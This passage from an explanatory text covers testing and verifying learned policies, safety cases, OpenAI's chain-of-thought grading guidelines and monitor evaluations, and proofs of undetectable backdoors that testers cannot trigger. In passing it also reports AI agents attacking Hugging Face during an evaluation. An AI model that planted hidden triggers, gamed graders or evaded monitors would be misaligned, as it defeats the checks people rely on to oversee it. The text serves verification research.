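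Passing a test can be weaker evidence of safety if the policy was trained on the test scenarios. A policy that never fails will always complete 2,995 trials without a failure, while a policy that fails in 0.1% of trials will do so only 5% of the time. The safe policy is therefore 20 times as likely to pass. Suppose the developer had trained both policies on those same 2,995 scenarios, and that this raised the unsafe policy's chance of passing to 80%. The safe policy would then be only 1.25 times as likely to pass, even though the test results would look the same.

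The checker can allow for reuse by running more scenarios. If the developer could have chosen from m policies, the chance that any policy with a failure rate of at least p passes all n scenarios is at most m(1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below 5% with p = 0.001, the checker needs 2,995 scenarios for one policy and 5,989 for 20 policies, only about twice as many.

The test needs many more scenarios if the developer optimises the policy's weights against it. Amir and colleagues' small robot networks have 483 parameters, counting the usual bias terms. At 32 bits per parameter, there are 2¹⁵⁴⁵⁶ possible networks, and the same formula requires about 10.7 million scenarios. This number is very cautious, because training could not have produced most of those networks. But the checker could justify a smaller number only by knowing something about the training process.

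A simpler solution is to draw fresh scenarios once the policy is final, as the trial-count bound requires anyway. This restores the original 20-to-1 ratio no matter how the developer trained the policy, so the tester doesn't need the training record.

Testing a policy in new scenarios doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The vehicle that crashed into a wall was obeying a rule against accelerating within two metres of it. If a developer trained a policy with a penalty for breaking that rule, the policy could obey it in every new scenario and still hit the wall. Obeying the rule might have been a useful sign of careful driving before this training, but afterwards it would mostly show that the penalty had worked.

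A sound proof doesn't weaken in this way. If it covers every modelled state, a policy that violates the requirement cannot pass, however hard the developer has optimised against the check. When Gross used feedback from a verifier to repair the network for a taxi-like vehicle, the second verdict was therefore as strong as it would have been for a network being verified for the first time.

This protection holds only if the requirement, the environment model and the verifier's code are correct. Verifiers sometimes pass policies that they should reject, and a long search for policies that pass could find one of these by accident. A second verifier that was not used in training would reduce this risk.

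OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, programs called *graders* help determine the reward by scoring the model's work. If a grader also scores the chain of thought, training might change how the model writes about its reasoning without changing what it does, which would make the text weaker evidence about its behaviour.

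OpenAI published guidelines for this stage of training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. According to The Indian Express, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. The guideline doesn't show that OpenAI has always trained its models this way, and graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated the consequences, and in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

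An outside tester would have had difficulty discovering this accident from the finished models. The training record can show whether a monitor's evidence might be compromised, but finding out how much harm was done takes a separate measurement. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour both during training and before deployment.

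### Why certification bodies ask about the process

Some required failure rates are too low to establish by testing. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company that decides the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars would have to crash less than once in 100 million miles, and the company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a crash to show this with 95% confidence. Aviation rules are stricter and generally require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Regulators therefore also look at how a company specified, built and checked its product.

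Companies often combine this evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a learned policy might include a model-checking result, training records and an argument that the environment model is accurate. Evidence about the training process and evidence about the finished policy can therefore support the same conclusion.

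Three efforts have tried to define what process evidence machine learning requires:

- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, uses the term *learning assurance* for planned steps that give confidence that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. These steps cover the data, the training, and the trained model both before and after its installation in the final system. EASA's 2024 guidance covered supervised and unsupervised learning, and left reinforcement learning for later.
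- The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on an aviation standard known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They planned to limit its first edition to supervised learning, with models that no longer change in use.
- Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, in 2021. It has stages for the safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. It was also designed around supervised learning, and in 2025 York researchers proposed an adaptation called AMLAS-RL for reinforcement learning.

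Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into this framework because it has no fixed data set to inspect before training begins. In supervised learning, an assessor can ask whether the examples cover the conditions in which the system will operate. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, which change as the policy changes. An assessor would instead have to examine the simulator, the reward function and the agent's exploration.

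Even a good training process can't show that a particular policy is safe, since the same well-documented procedure could produce a safe policy with one seed and an unsafe one with another. Process evidence is stronger when it concerns something every seed shares, such as an error in the reward function or a simulator without icy roads.

OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November 2026, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

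Outside assessors are also beginning to examine training. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI will give four organisations access to resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Testing the finished model can't settle this, because a model might behave well despite such an incentive, or badly without one.

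Assessors need to trust the records they receive. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Apollo can publish what it learns from these employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. By contrast, an assessor who has the finished policy and an environment model can reproduce a model-checking result without relying on the developer's account of training.

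Records can also be too long for people to read. Researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Mother Jones reports that the researchers described these other agents as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The attack happened during an evaluation, but the logs of a large training run would present the same difficulty. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, which protects the records but doesn't make them easier to analyse.

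### Certificates that don't depend on training

Developers can pursue safety during training and still give an outsider something to check without the training record. One way is to produce a *certificate* along with the policy. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state, and it must meet three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. From any state that isn't unsafe, the expected value of V after one step under the policy is no higher than its current value.
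3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a positive number.

If all three hold and the policy starts in state s₀, then

P(ever reaching an unsafe state) ≤ V(s₀)/λ.

To see why, imagine stopping each run as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. By the second condition, the average value of V after any number of steps is at most V(s₀). V is at least λ in runs that have reached an unsafe state and, by the first condition, at least 0 in the others. The average is therefore at least λ times the share of runs that have become unsafe, so this share can't exceed V(s₀)/λ. This holds for any number of steps, so the bound has no time limit.

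The earlier example of a vehicle that drives either fast or slowly provides a simple test. Let V be 1 at the crash, 0 at the goal and v at the start, with λ = 1. With the vehicle's one-step probabilities of crashing, staying put and reaching the goal, the second condition becomes

0.028 × 1 + 0.392v + 0.58 × 0 ≤ v,

which means that v must be at least 0.028/0.608, or about 0.046. The smallest valid certificate therefore gives exactly the crash probability that the model checker would calculate.

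A checker can test a claimed value of v without solving the equation. If a developer claims that v = 0.1, the left side is 0.0672, which is less than 0.1, so the checker can accept that the crash probability is at most 10%. If the developer claims that v = 0.04, the left side is about 0.0437, which is more than 0.04, so the checker rejects the certificate. The policy could still be safe, because its true crash probability of 4.6% would meet a limit of 5%, and a certificate with v = 0.05 would prove it.

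A looser certificate can remain valid after the policy changes. If retraining raises the probability of driving fast from 0.2 to 0.3, the vehicle crashes in one step with probability 0.037 and stays put with probability 0.343. With v = 0.1, the left side becomes 0.0713, which is below v, so the certificate still holds. With v = 0.046, it becomes about 0.053, which is above v, so the tighter certificate fails and the developer has to find another.

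The conditions contain the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, but nothing about training. If V meets the conditions, the bound is valid whether the developer trained V as a neural network alongside the policy, calculated it with a solver or guessed it.

For a small number of states, the checker can test a certificate's conditions one state at a time, using only the policy's outputs. With continuous states, it has to prove that the conditions hold for infinitely many states at once. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that verifying a learned certificate is a problem in its own right, and is as difficult to scale as verifying other neural networks. The check doesn't depend on which algorithm trained the policy, but it typically requires the weights of both the policy and the certificate, as well as bounds on how the environment can respond.

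For the bound to be a proof, the conditions have to hold at every state the policy could reach before becoming unsafe, so testing them only at sampled states is not enough. The developer trained V to meet the conditions at certain states, and the reuse problem can return if the checker tests V at the same ones. Fresh samples can still miss a small region where the expected value of V rises, and the policy might enter that region in every run.

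Some systems also use certificates at runtime to replace or reject actions that would break the conditions. The checker then has to verify the policy and this filter together. Marzari and colleagues report that *shielding*, one version of this approach, has so far worked mainly in small environments with discrete states.

A regulator could accept a certificate from a company that revealed nothing about training. The certificate would still require an environment model, because the second condition depends on what happens after each action. Without an adequate model, the regulator would have to rely on tests, and the training record would still be useful.

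## Comparing training algorithms with a single verifier

A developer choosing between DDQN, Reinforce and PPO may want to know which tends to produce the safest policies. A verifier that examines only the finished policies can apply the same test to all of them. Training records can't be used for this comparison because they differ from one algorithm to another.

A fair comparison uses the same requirements, environment, verifier and time limit for every policy. If the verifier uses the networks' weights, the networks should also be the same size, since smaller ones are usually easier to analyse. Gross and Spieker used only PPO, so their experiments couldn't compare algorithms. Amir and colleagues used all three algorithms on the same navigation task.

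### Six requirements and 4,680 queries

All 780 policies learned from the same reward. Besides the final bonus or penalty, it increased as the robot approached its target and included a small deduction for every step. With success rates of at least 96% for every policy, there was little reason to prefer one over another. Amir and colleagues used Marabou, the constraint solver described earlier, to check six requirements:

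- **Three collision requirements.** An obstacle is less than 18.5 cm away, either straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right. All the other sensors show at least 20 cm of free space. The policy must not drive forward.
- **No alternating loop.** The policy must not turn right and then immediately left. These turns return the robot to its original position, so a deterministic policy would repeat them forever.
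- **No left cycle and no right cycle.** The policy must not make 12 turns in the same direction. Each turn is 30°, so the robot would complete a full circle and start again.

To check for loops, the verifier needs a description of how the sensor readings change after each turn. Amir and colleagues placed the sensors 30° apart, the same angle as a turn, so a right turn shifts six of the seven readings by one position and adds only one new reading. The verifier could therefore track the readings through 12 turns without a map. This works only because the robot turns on the spot and the obstacles are stationary.

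Checking six requirements on each of 780 policies required 4,680 queries, each with a 12-hour limit. Marabou usually solved the collision queries in seconds and the alternating-loop queries in minutes. The full-cycle queries usually took hours, and many timed out.

### What the verifier found

The table gives the number of policies that violated each requirement. The total is 260 per algorithm, except where the table gives the number of queries that Marabou resolved.

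| Requirement | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these three | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
| Left cycle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Right cycle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision requirement, meaning that they would drive towards a nearby obstacle for at least one combination of sensor readings. The result doesn't show how often such readings occur, and they were probably rare in training. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks.

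Policies trained with PPO had the fewest collision violations but were more prone to alternating loops than those trained with Reinforce. Amir and colleagues conclude that PPO produced the safest policies in their setting. They caution that these safer policies are more robust in unusual situations but do not necessarily perform better.

Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical robot and report that the flaws found by the verifier were real. They published a video of some trials but no counts. The trials support the verifier's counterexamples, but without counts they can't be used to compare the algorithms.

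### Unresolved queries can change the ranking

Marabou left 451 of the 1,560 queries about full cycles unresolved. Amir and colleagues excluded these when they calculated how often each algorithm's policies violated the requirements. This could bias the comparison, because the networks that are hardest to analyse may also be unusually safe or unsafe.

The last column below shows the possible share of violations, from none of the unresolved queries being a violation to all of them.

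| Algorithm | Violations found | Unresolved | Share of resolved queries | Possible share of all 520 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 112 | 270 | 44.8% | 22% to 73% |
| Reinforce | 125 | 113 | 30.7% | 24% to 46% |
| PPO | 56 | 68 | 12.4% | 11% to 24% |

PPO would have fewer violations than Reinforce however the unresolved queries turned out, though possibly by only one, since PPO could have at most 124 and Reinforce had at least 125. DDQN had the highest violation rate among resolved queries, but its rank is uncertain because more than half of its queries were unresolved. It could have anywhere from 112 to 382 violations.

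### Why a gradient attack ranks the algorithms differently

A *gradient attack* is a faster way to look for violations. It starts from one input and repeatedly changes that input in the direction that most increases the network's score for the forbidden action. Amir and colleagues ran this attack on all 780 policies for the three collision requirements. Each attack started at the centre of the permitted inputs and took 40 steps.

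| Algorithm | Violations found by the verifier | Violations found by the attack | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| Total | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

A developer who used only the attack would have concluded that DDQN policies had far fewer collision violations than Reinforce policies, although the numbers were almost equal. Running the attack from more starting points would probably have found more violations, but not necessarily in the same proportion for each algorithm.

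The attack can be applied to policies trained by any algorithm, but it may still be better at finding flaws in some algorithms' policies than in others. A complete verifier avoids this problem on the queries it finishes, but the comparison can still be biased if more queries time out for one algorithm than for another.

### A safety margin that depended on the algorithm

The verifier's check also differed slightly between algorithms. Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if the score for "forward" exceeded both other scores by a set margin. The margin was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. When checking for loops, they divided the margin by the number of steps in the query.

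The three algorithms produce outputs on different scales, so a separate margin was chosen for each. The gap between the highest and second-highest outputs was measured in 100 episodes per algorithm, and the margin was set larger than 75% of these gaps.

But a deterministic policy takes the action with the highest score, however small its lead. A policy could therefore drive into an obstacle and still pass the check if that action's lead was below the margin. The violations that Marabou found are real, but there may be others with a smaller lead, even in the two policies that passed every check.

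Using a margin can also lead to different verdicts on policies that behave identically. Suppose a network's scores for forward, left and right are 3, 1 and 0. Doubling all the weights and biases in its last layer changes the scores to 6, 2 and 0. Both networks drive forward, but with a margin of 3, only the second would fail. With no margin, the check would depend only on which score is highest, and it could be run without knowing which algorithm trained the network.

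Removing the margin might reduce PPO's lead. PPO policies passed 180 collision checks, compared with 19 for Reinforce and 15 for DDQN, so PPO has the most verdicts that could change.

The loop results also depend on the policies being deterministic. A Reinforce or PPO policy that sampled its actions would normally break out of an alternating loop eventually, so the 214 and 145 loop violations apply only if the robot always takes the most probable action.

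### From verdicts on policies to claims about algorithms

A verdict on one policy doesn't depend on how many others the developer trained. A claim about an algorithm is different because it concerns policies that don't exist yet. It can be written as

p(A, h) = the probability that algorithm A, with settings h and a new random seed, produces a policy that violates the requirement.

Each seed provides one independent observation of this probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how researchers recognised the problem of using too few seeds. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that changing only the seed could produce very different learning curves. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons based on five runs per task could suggest an improvement more than half the time even when there was none.

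*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives a more recent measure of the problem. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

Amir and colleagues' 52 seeds per algorithm are a large number by these standards. But the five checkpoints from each seed tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between them is ρ, the 260 policies provide roughly as much information as

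260 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. This gives 260 if the checkpoints are unrelated and 52 if they always agree.

Amir and colleagues don't report whether chance could explain the differences between algorithms. A rough check, which is not from their paper, divides the difference between two shares of violations by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The table gives the absolute value of z for PPO and Reinforce under this normal approximation, first treating all 260 policies as independent and then counting only the 52 seeds. A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

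| Requirement | PPO violations | Reinforce violations | z with n = 260 | z with n = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating loop | 82.3% | 55.8% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Obstacle to the left | 75.4% | 98.1% | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Obstacle straight ahead | 75.8% | 97.7% | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Obstacle to the right | 79.6% | 96.9% | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Any collision | 90.8% | 98.5% | 3.9 | 1.8 |

In the cautious case, Reinforce's advantage on loops and PPO's advantage on each collision requirement remain significant. PPO's lead on "any collision" is no longer significant, and would be only if ρ were below about 0.76.

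The approximation is also poor for "any collision" because so few policies passed. The shares correspond to about five of 52 PPO policies and one Reinforce policy without a collision violation. Under an exact test, a gap this large would occur about 20% of the time if the algorithms were equally good.

Making many comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for. Six requirements and three pairs of algorithms give 18 comparisons, so the simplest correction raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.0. The loop result barely passes this threshold, and the result for an obstacle to the right no longer passes.

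When every seed gives the same result, an interval for the probability that a new seed will do the same is more useful than a comparison. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which don't shrink to a single point in this case. If all 50 seeds succeed, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. DDQN's alternating loops occurred in all 52 seeds, so the same formula gives an interval of 93.1% to 100% for the probability that a new seed would produce a policy with this flaw, if the training setup and the selection of policies stay the same.

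### Policies can forget what they learned

Checkpoints from the same seed show whether a policy keeps a safe behaviour after learning it, though they add little evidence about how often an algorithm succeeds. Amir and colleagues looked for cases where one checkpoint passed a check for full cycles and a later one from the same seed failed it. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO.

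DDQN had the most cases of forgetting even though its policies had the fewest opportunities to forget, because they passed only 138 of these checks, compared with 282 for Reinforce and 396 for PPO. Unresolved queries can hide a case of forgetting but can't create one, so the number of cases for each algorithm is a minimum. Amir and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its limits on how much the policy can change in one update.

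Other experiments also show large swings in scores late in training. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, policies trained with DQN, the predecessor of DDQN, had scores with a typical standard deviation of between 5.1 and 21.0 points over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. A comparison that used only the final checkpoint could therefore depend on exactly when training stopped.

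Safety can also decline while performance stays high. In 2020, Corsi and colleagues measured a navigation robot's *safe rate* throughout training. The safe rate is the share of an input region in which a policy satisfies a requirement. It fell after the robot had learned to complete its task reliably, as the robot began to take shorter paths closer to obstacles. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best success rate might have missed a safer one.

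### Tuning and selection

Amir and colleagues used one set of training settings per algorithm, so they compared three configurations rather than the algorithms in general. DDQN might have done better with different settings.

Tuning can reverse the ranking of two training algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, with up to about 200 policies trained for each combination of algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL scored lower than BCQ with settings based on the original papers, but higher after tuning. The choice of datasets could also change the ranking. These results concern performance rather than safety.

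Safety may be less sensitive to tuning for some algorithms. In *CRAX*, lowering PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 more than doubled the reward of three PPO-based methods on one task and moved them ahead of a competitor. But for the three methods whose safety the paper examined, the cost of unsafe behaviour stayed close to its limit under most settings. This might be expected of methods that train towards a cost limit. The algorithms in the robot study had no such limit, so their safety could depend more on the settings.

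A fairer comparison would give each algorithm the same tuning budget and then evaluate it on new seeds, since the winning settings might just have been lucky on the tuning seeds. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, using 200 tuning trials and separate seeds for the final results.

Because every policy needed a 96% success rate, the robot study compares policies that a developer might consider using, not the typical result of each algorithm. Amir and colleagues report how many policies they kept but not how many they rejected. Suppose nine in ten runs of one algorithm met the rule, but only one in ten runs of another did. The second algorithm's remaining policies might look safer, but a developer would have to train nine times as many policies with it to get the same number of candidates.

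### Other checks, other rankings

The choice of requirements also affects the ranking. PPO was better than Reinforce on collisions but worse on alternating loops, so which was better overall depends on how much each flaw matters. The six requirements in the robot study were also incomplete. They don't cover moving obstacles, for example, and an algorithm that did well on them might do badly around moving obstacles. In their paper on CROP, Marzari and colleagues argue that writing requirements for every unsafe behaviour is impractical when the surroundings change.

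Even with one verifier, a comparison can be misleading if each policy faces different situations. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, compared seven training methods, using five seeds and the same network architecture for each. They calculated every action a policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then simulated nine of these actions to see whether any caused a collision. Their *safety rate* is the share of states along each policy's own runs that passed this check. They note that this rate doesn't prove the robot is safe over a whole run.

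| Method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, with no safety constraint | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO, which penalises average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, which penalises the worst outcomes | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

He and colleagues, who developed VIA, point out that RCPO had a lower average cost but VIA had a higher safety rate, and conclude that average cost can miss risks. The difference in cost is weak evidence for this, since it was only 0.35 and the standard deviation between seeds was about 1.5.

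TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO even though it collided almost four times as often, which raises doubts about the safety rate itself. This may be because the rate counts every state equally, so a long stretch of harmless driving can outweigh the few dangerous states before a crash. The policies also took different routes, so the check didn't cover the same states for each. When He and colleagues tested VIA on a physical robot, the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, but the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%.

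Amir and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every policy on the same range of sensor readings, but some of these readings may never occur in practice.

Statistical tests can compare policies that are too complex for Marabou. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) applied one such test to 25 publicly available policies for four simulated robots. The policies came from seven training algorithms, including PPO, TRPO and ARS (which makes random changes to the weights). To pass, a policy had to complete a series of random scenarios without reaching an unsafe state. Passing would show with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

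Only six policies passed. ARS passed on Ant, a four-legged robot, and failed on Walker2d, a two-legged one, while TD3 did the opposite. Each algorithm had only one policy per robot, so these results apply to individual policies. A policy below the 1% limit can also fail the test, because the test allows no failures.

### Choosing a policy from a pool

A developer who needs a single safe policy can use verification to filter a pool of candidates, and may not need to know which algorithm is best. Each candidate's result is valid regardless of how the others performed. In the robot study, 28 policies passed all three collision checks, 24 trained with PPO and four with Reinforce. Only two of the 28 also met the loop requirements.

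An algorithm that does better on average at meeting one requirement won't necessarily produce the best policies. Reinforce produced 115 policies without an alternating loop, compared with 45 for PPO, but none of the 115 passed every other check.

The pool may also have to be large. If one PPO policy in 130 passes all six requirements, as in this study, a developer would need about 390 independent policies for a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. Additional checkpoints from the same seeds would help less than new seeds, because checkpoints from the same seed tend to share the same flaws.

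The developer can also use the verifier to compare other qualities of the policies that pass. Amir and colleagues measured how far away an obstacle had to be before each of the two remaining policies would drive towards it. One required slightly more than 0.42 metres, and the other at least 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy might take longer routes or fail to reach a target close to an obstacle, so a developer might prefer the other one.

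## What outputs alone cannot reveal

If two policies give the same output for every input that a tester tries, they get the same test results, even if they act differently on other inputs. Suppose policies A and B control the same robot and differ for only one combination of sensor readings, where A stops and B drives into an obstacle. A tester can't distinguish them without trying that combination.

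How much this matters depends on whether the combination will occur in use. If it occurs by chance in one run in a million, the 2,995 trials that would exclude a failure rate of 0.1% have only a 0.3% chance of including it. A single robot might never encounter it, but a fleet of 1,000 robots, each making 100 runs a day, would encounter it about every ten days. The combination's rarity offers no protection against somebody who knows it and can bring it about.

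A policy's outputs on tested inputs don't show what it would do on the inputs that the tester leaves out. For a policy without memory, a complete list of inputs and outputs fully describes its behaviour. The full taxi model from the 2022 COOL-MC experiments has 8,576 states, so a checker could query a policy in every one. But the robot in Amir and colleagues' work receives nine continuous numbers, which allow far too many combinations to try.

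### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only on a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a customer could detect one. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

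Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that h̃ puts in the opposite class. If the two classes are 1 and −1, then h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from a classifier h produced by honest training. Suppose an algorithm A examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges that someone has tampered with it. Its advantage over guessing is

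|P(A outputs 1 for h̃) − P(A outputs 1 for h)|.

The advantage is 0 for an algorithm that ignores the classifier and 1 for one that is always right. For an undetectable backdoor, the advantage of every efficient algorithm must shrink faster than any power of 1/n, where n is a security parameter that the attacker can raise by using longer keys. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n.

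Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of undetectability by the detector's access:

- A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if the condition holds for algorithms that can only query the classifier.
- It is *white-box undetectable* if the condition also holds for algorithms that receive a complete description of the classifier, including its weights.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every procedure that trains classifiers, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key,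 a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

This also defeats testers who search for failures instead of sampling at random. Adaptive stress testing works best when near misses can guide the search towards a collision, but an almost valid signature has no more effect than any other input. A tester who tried to guess a 128-bit trigger, making a trillion queries per second for ten billion years, would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

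Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't produce a new one without the backdoor's key. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change its weights.

The proofs concern classifiers trained on labelled examples rather than reinforcement learning policies. But a deterministic policy that chooses between two actions also sorts inputs into two classes, and the signature argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the original function. The argument should therefore apply to a policy if an attacker can control part of what the policy observes and the observation is large enough to contain a signature. Camera images and text are easily large enough, but the simulated taxi's state is too small, since 14 bits are enough to number all 8,576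 states. A tester can also try every one of those states.

### When access to the weights doesn't help

A checker who can read the weights may notice a network's extra machinery for checking signatures, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct white-box undetectable backdoors, but only for particular training methods. The main construction uses *random Fourier features*, a method in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

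The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. If they are, no efficient algorithm can detect the tampering, even given the weights and training data. A second construction gives the same guarantee for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption.

A training record could also accurately describe the data, the code and every step of training without exposing the backdoor. To rule out such a backdoor, the customer would have to supply the random numbers used in training or get proof that the company had drawn them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such checks suit a customer who buys only computing power. These checks are much harder to apply when the company also decides how to train the model.

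*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method, as long as the developer obfuscates the network afterwards. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might use it to protect its intellectual property. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation is possible.

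| Result | Training method | Access that doesn't reveal the backdoor | Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Outputs only | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Outputs, weights and training data | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, followed by obfuscation | Outputs and weights | No |

Neither white-box result shows that someone could hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary policy network. DDQN, Reinforce and PPO normally adjust every layer, whereas random-feature methods leave the first layer unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's initial weights could survive training by gradient descent. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. A customer could also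 refuse obfuscated networks.

### Proving safety without detecting tampering

Someone checking a policy may not need to know whether anyone has tampered with it. If a verifier proves that a robot never drives forward when its sensor readings show an obstacle ahead, no trigger hidden in those readings can make the robot drive forward. But the proof covers only that requirement, so a trigger could still make the robot turn in circles.

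The theorems limit how often a fast verifier can succeed. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers whose answers never change when the input changes slightly, and a verifier tries to prove this. A backdoored classifier lacks the property, so a sound verifier will never certify it. If the verifier certified a noticeable share of the honest classifiers, its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor. So where a white-box undetectable backdoor exists, a fast and sound verifier must fail on almost all of the honest classifiers too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness. A slower verifier could still succeed, and any proof it produced would be valid.

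Model checking queries the policy in every state the policy can reach in the environment model, so it will find a trigger that the model includes but miss one that the model leaves out. Suppose a warehouse robot collides whenever a certain sticker is in its camera's view. If the model has no variable for stickers, the checker never shows the policy an image that contains one.

Including the sticker isn't enough if the model makes its appearance random. If it appears in one run in a million and always causes a collision, Storm will compute a collision probability of 0.000001, and the policy will meet a limit of 1%. To protect against an attacker, the developer has to leave open whether the sticker appears, much as COOL-MC leaves some actions open when a fuel gauge is imprecise. Storm then computes the worst-case collision probability, which is 1.

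Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require detection. The customer adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs, so that a small change to the input can no longer cause a large change in the averaged output. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the customer will add can plant a backdoor that responds to a larger change. Averaging also changes which actions a policy takes, so the checker would have to verify the averaged version.

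### Policies that behave alike but differ inside

Honest training can also produce policies that behave identically in one environment and differently in another. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to control a simulated taxi, which must take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. Storm first computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs. The networks, each with a different seed, then learned to copy that policy's action in every state of the model. They were therefore trained by *behavioural cloning*, a form of supervised learning, and not by reinforcement learning.

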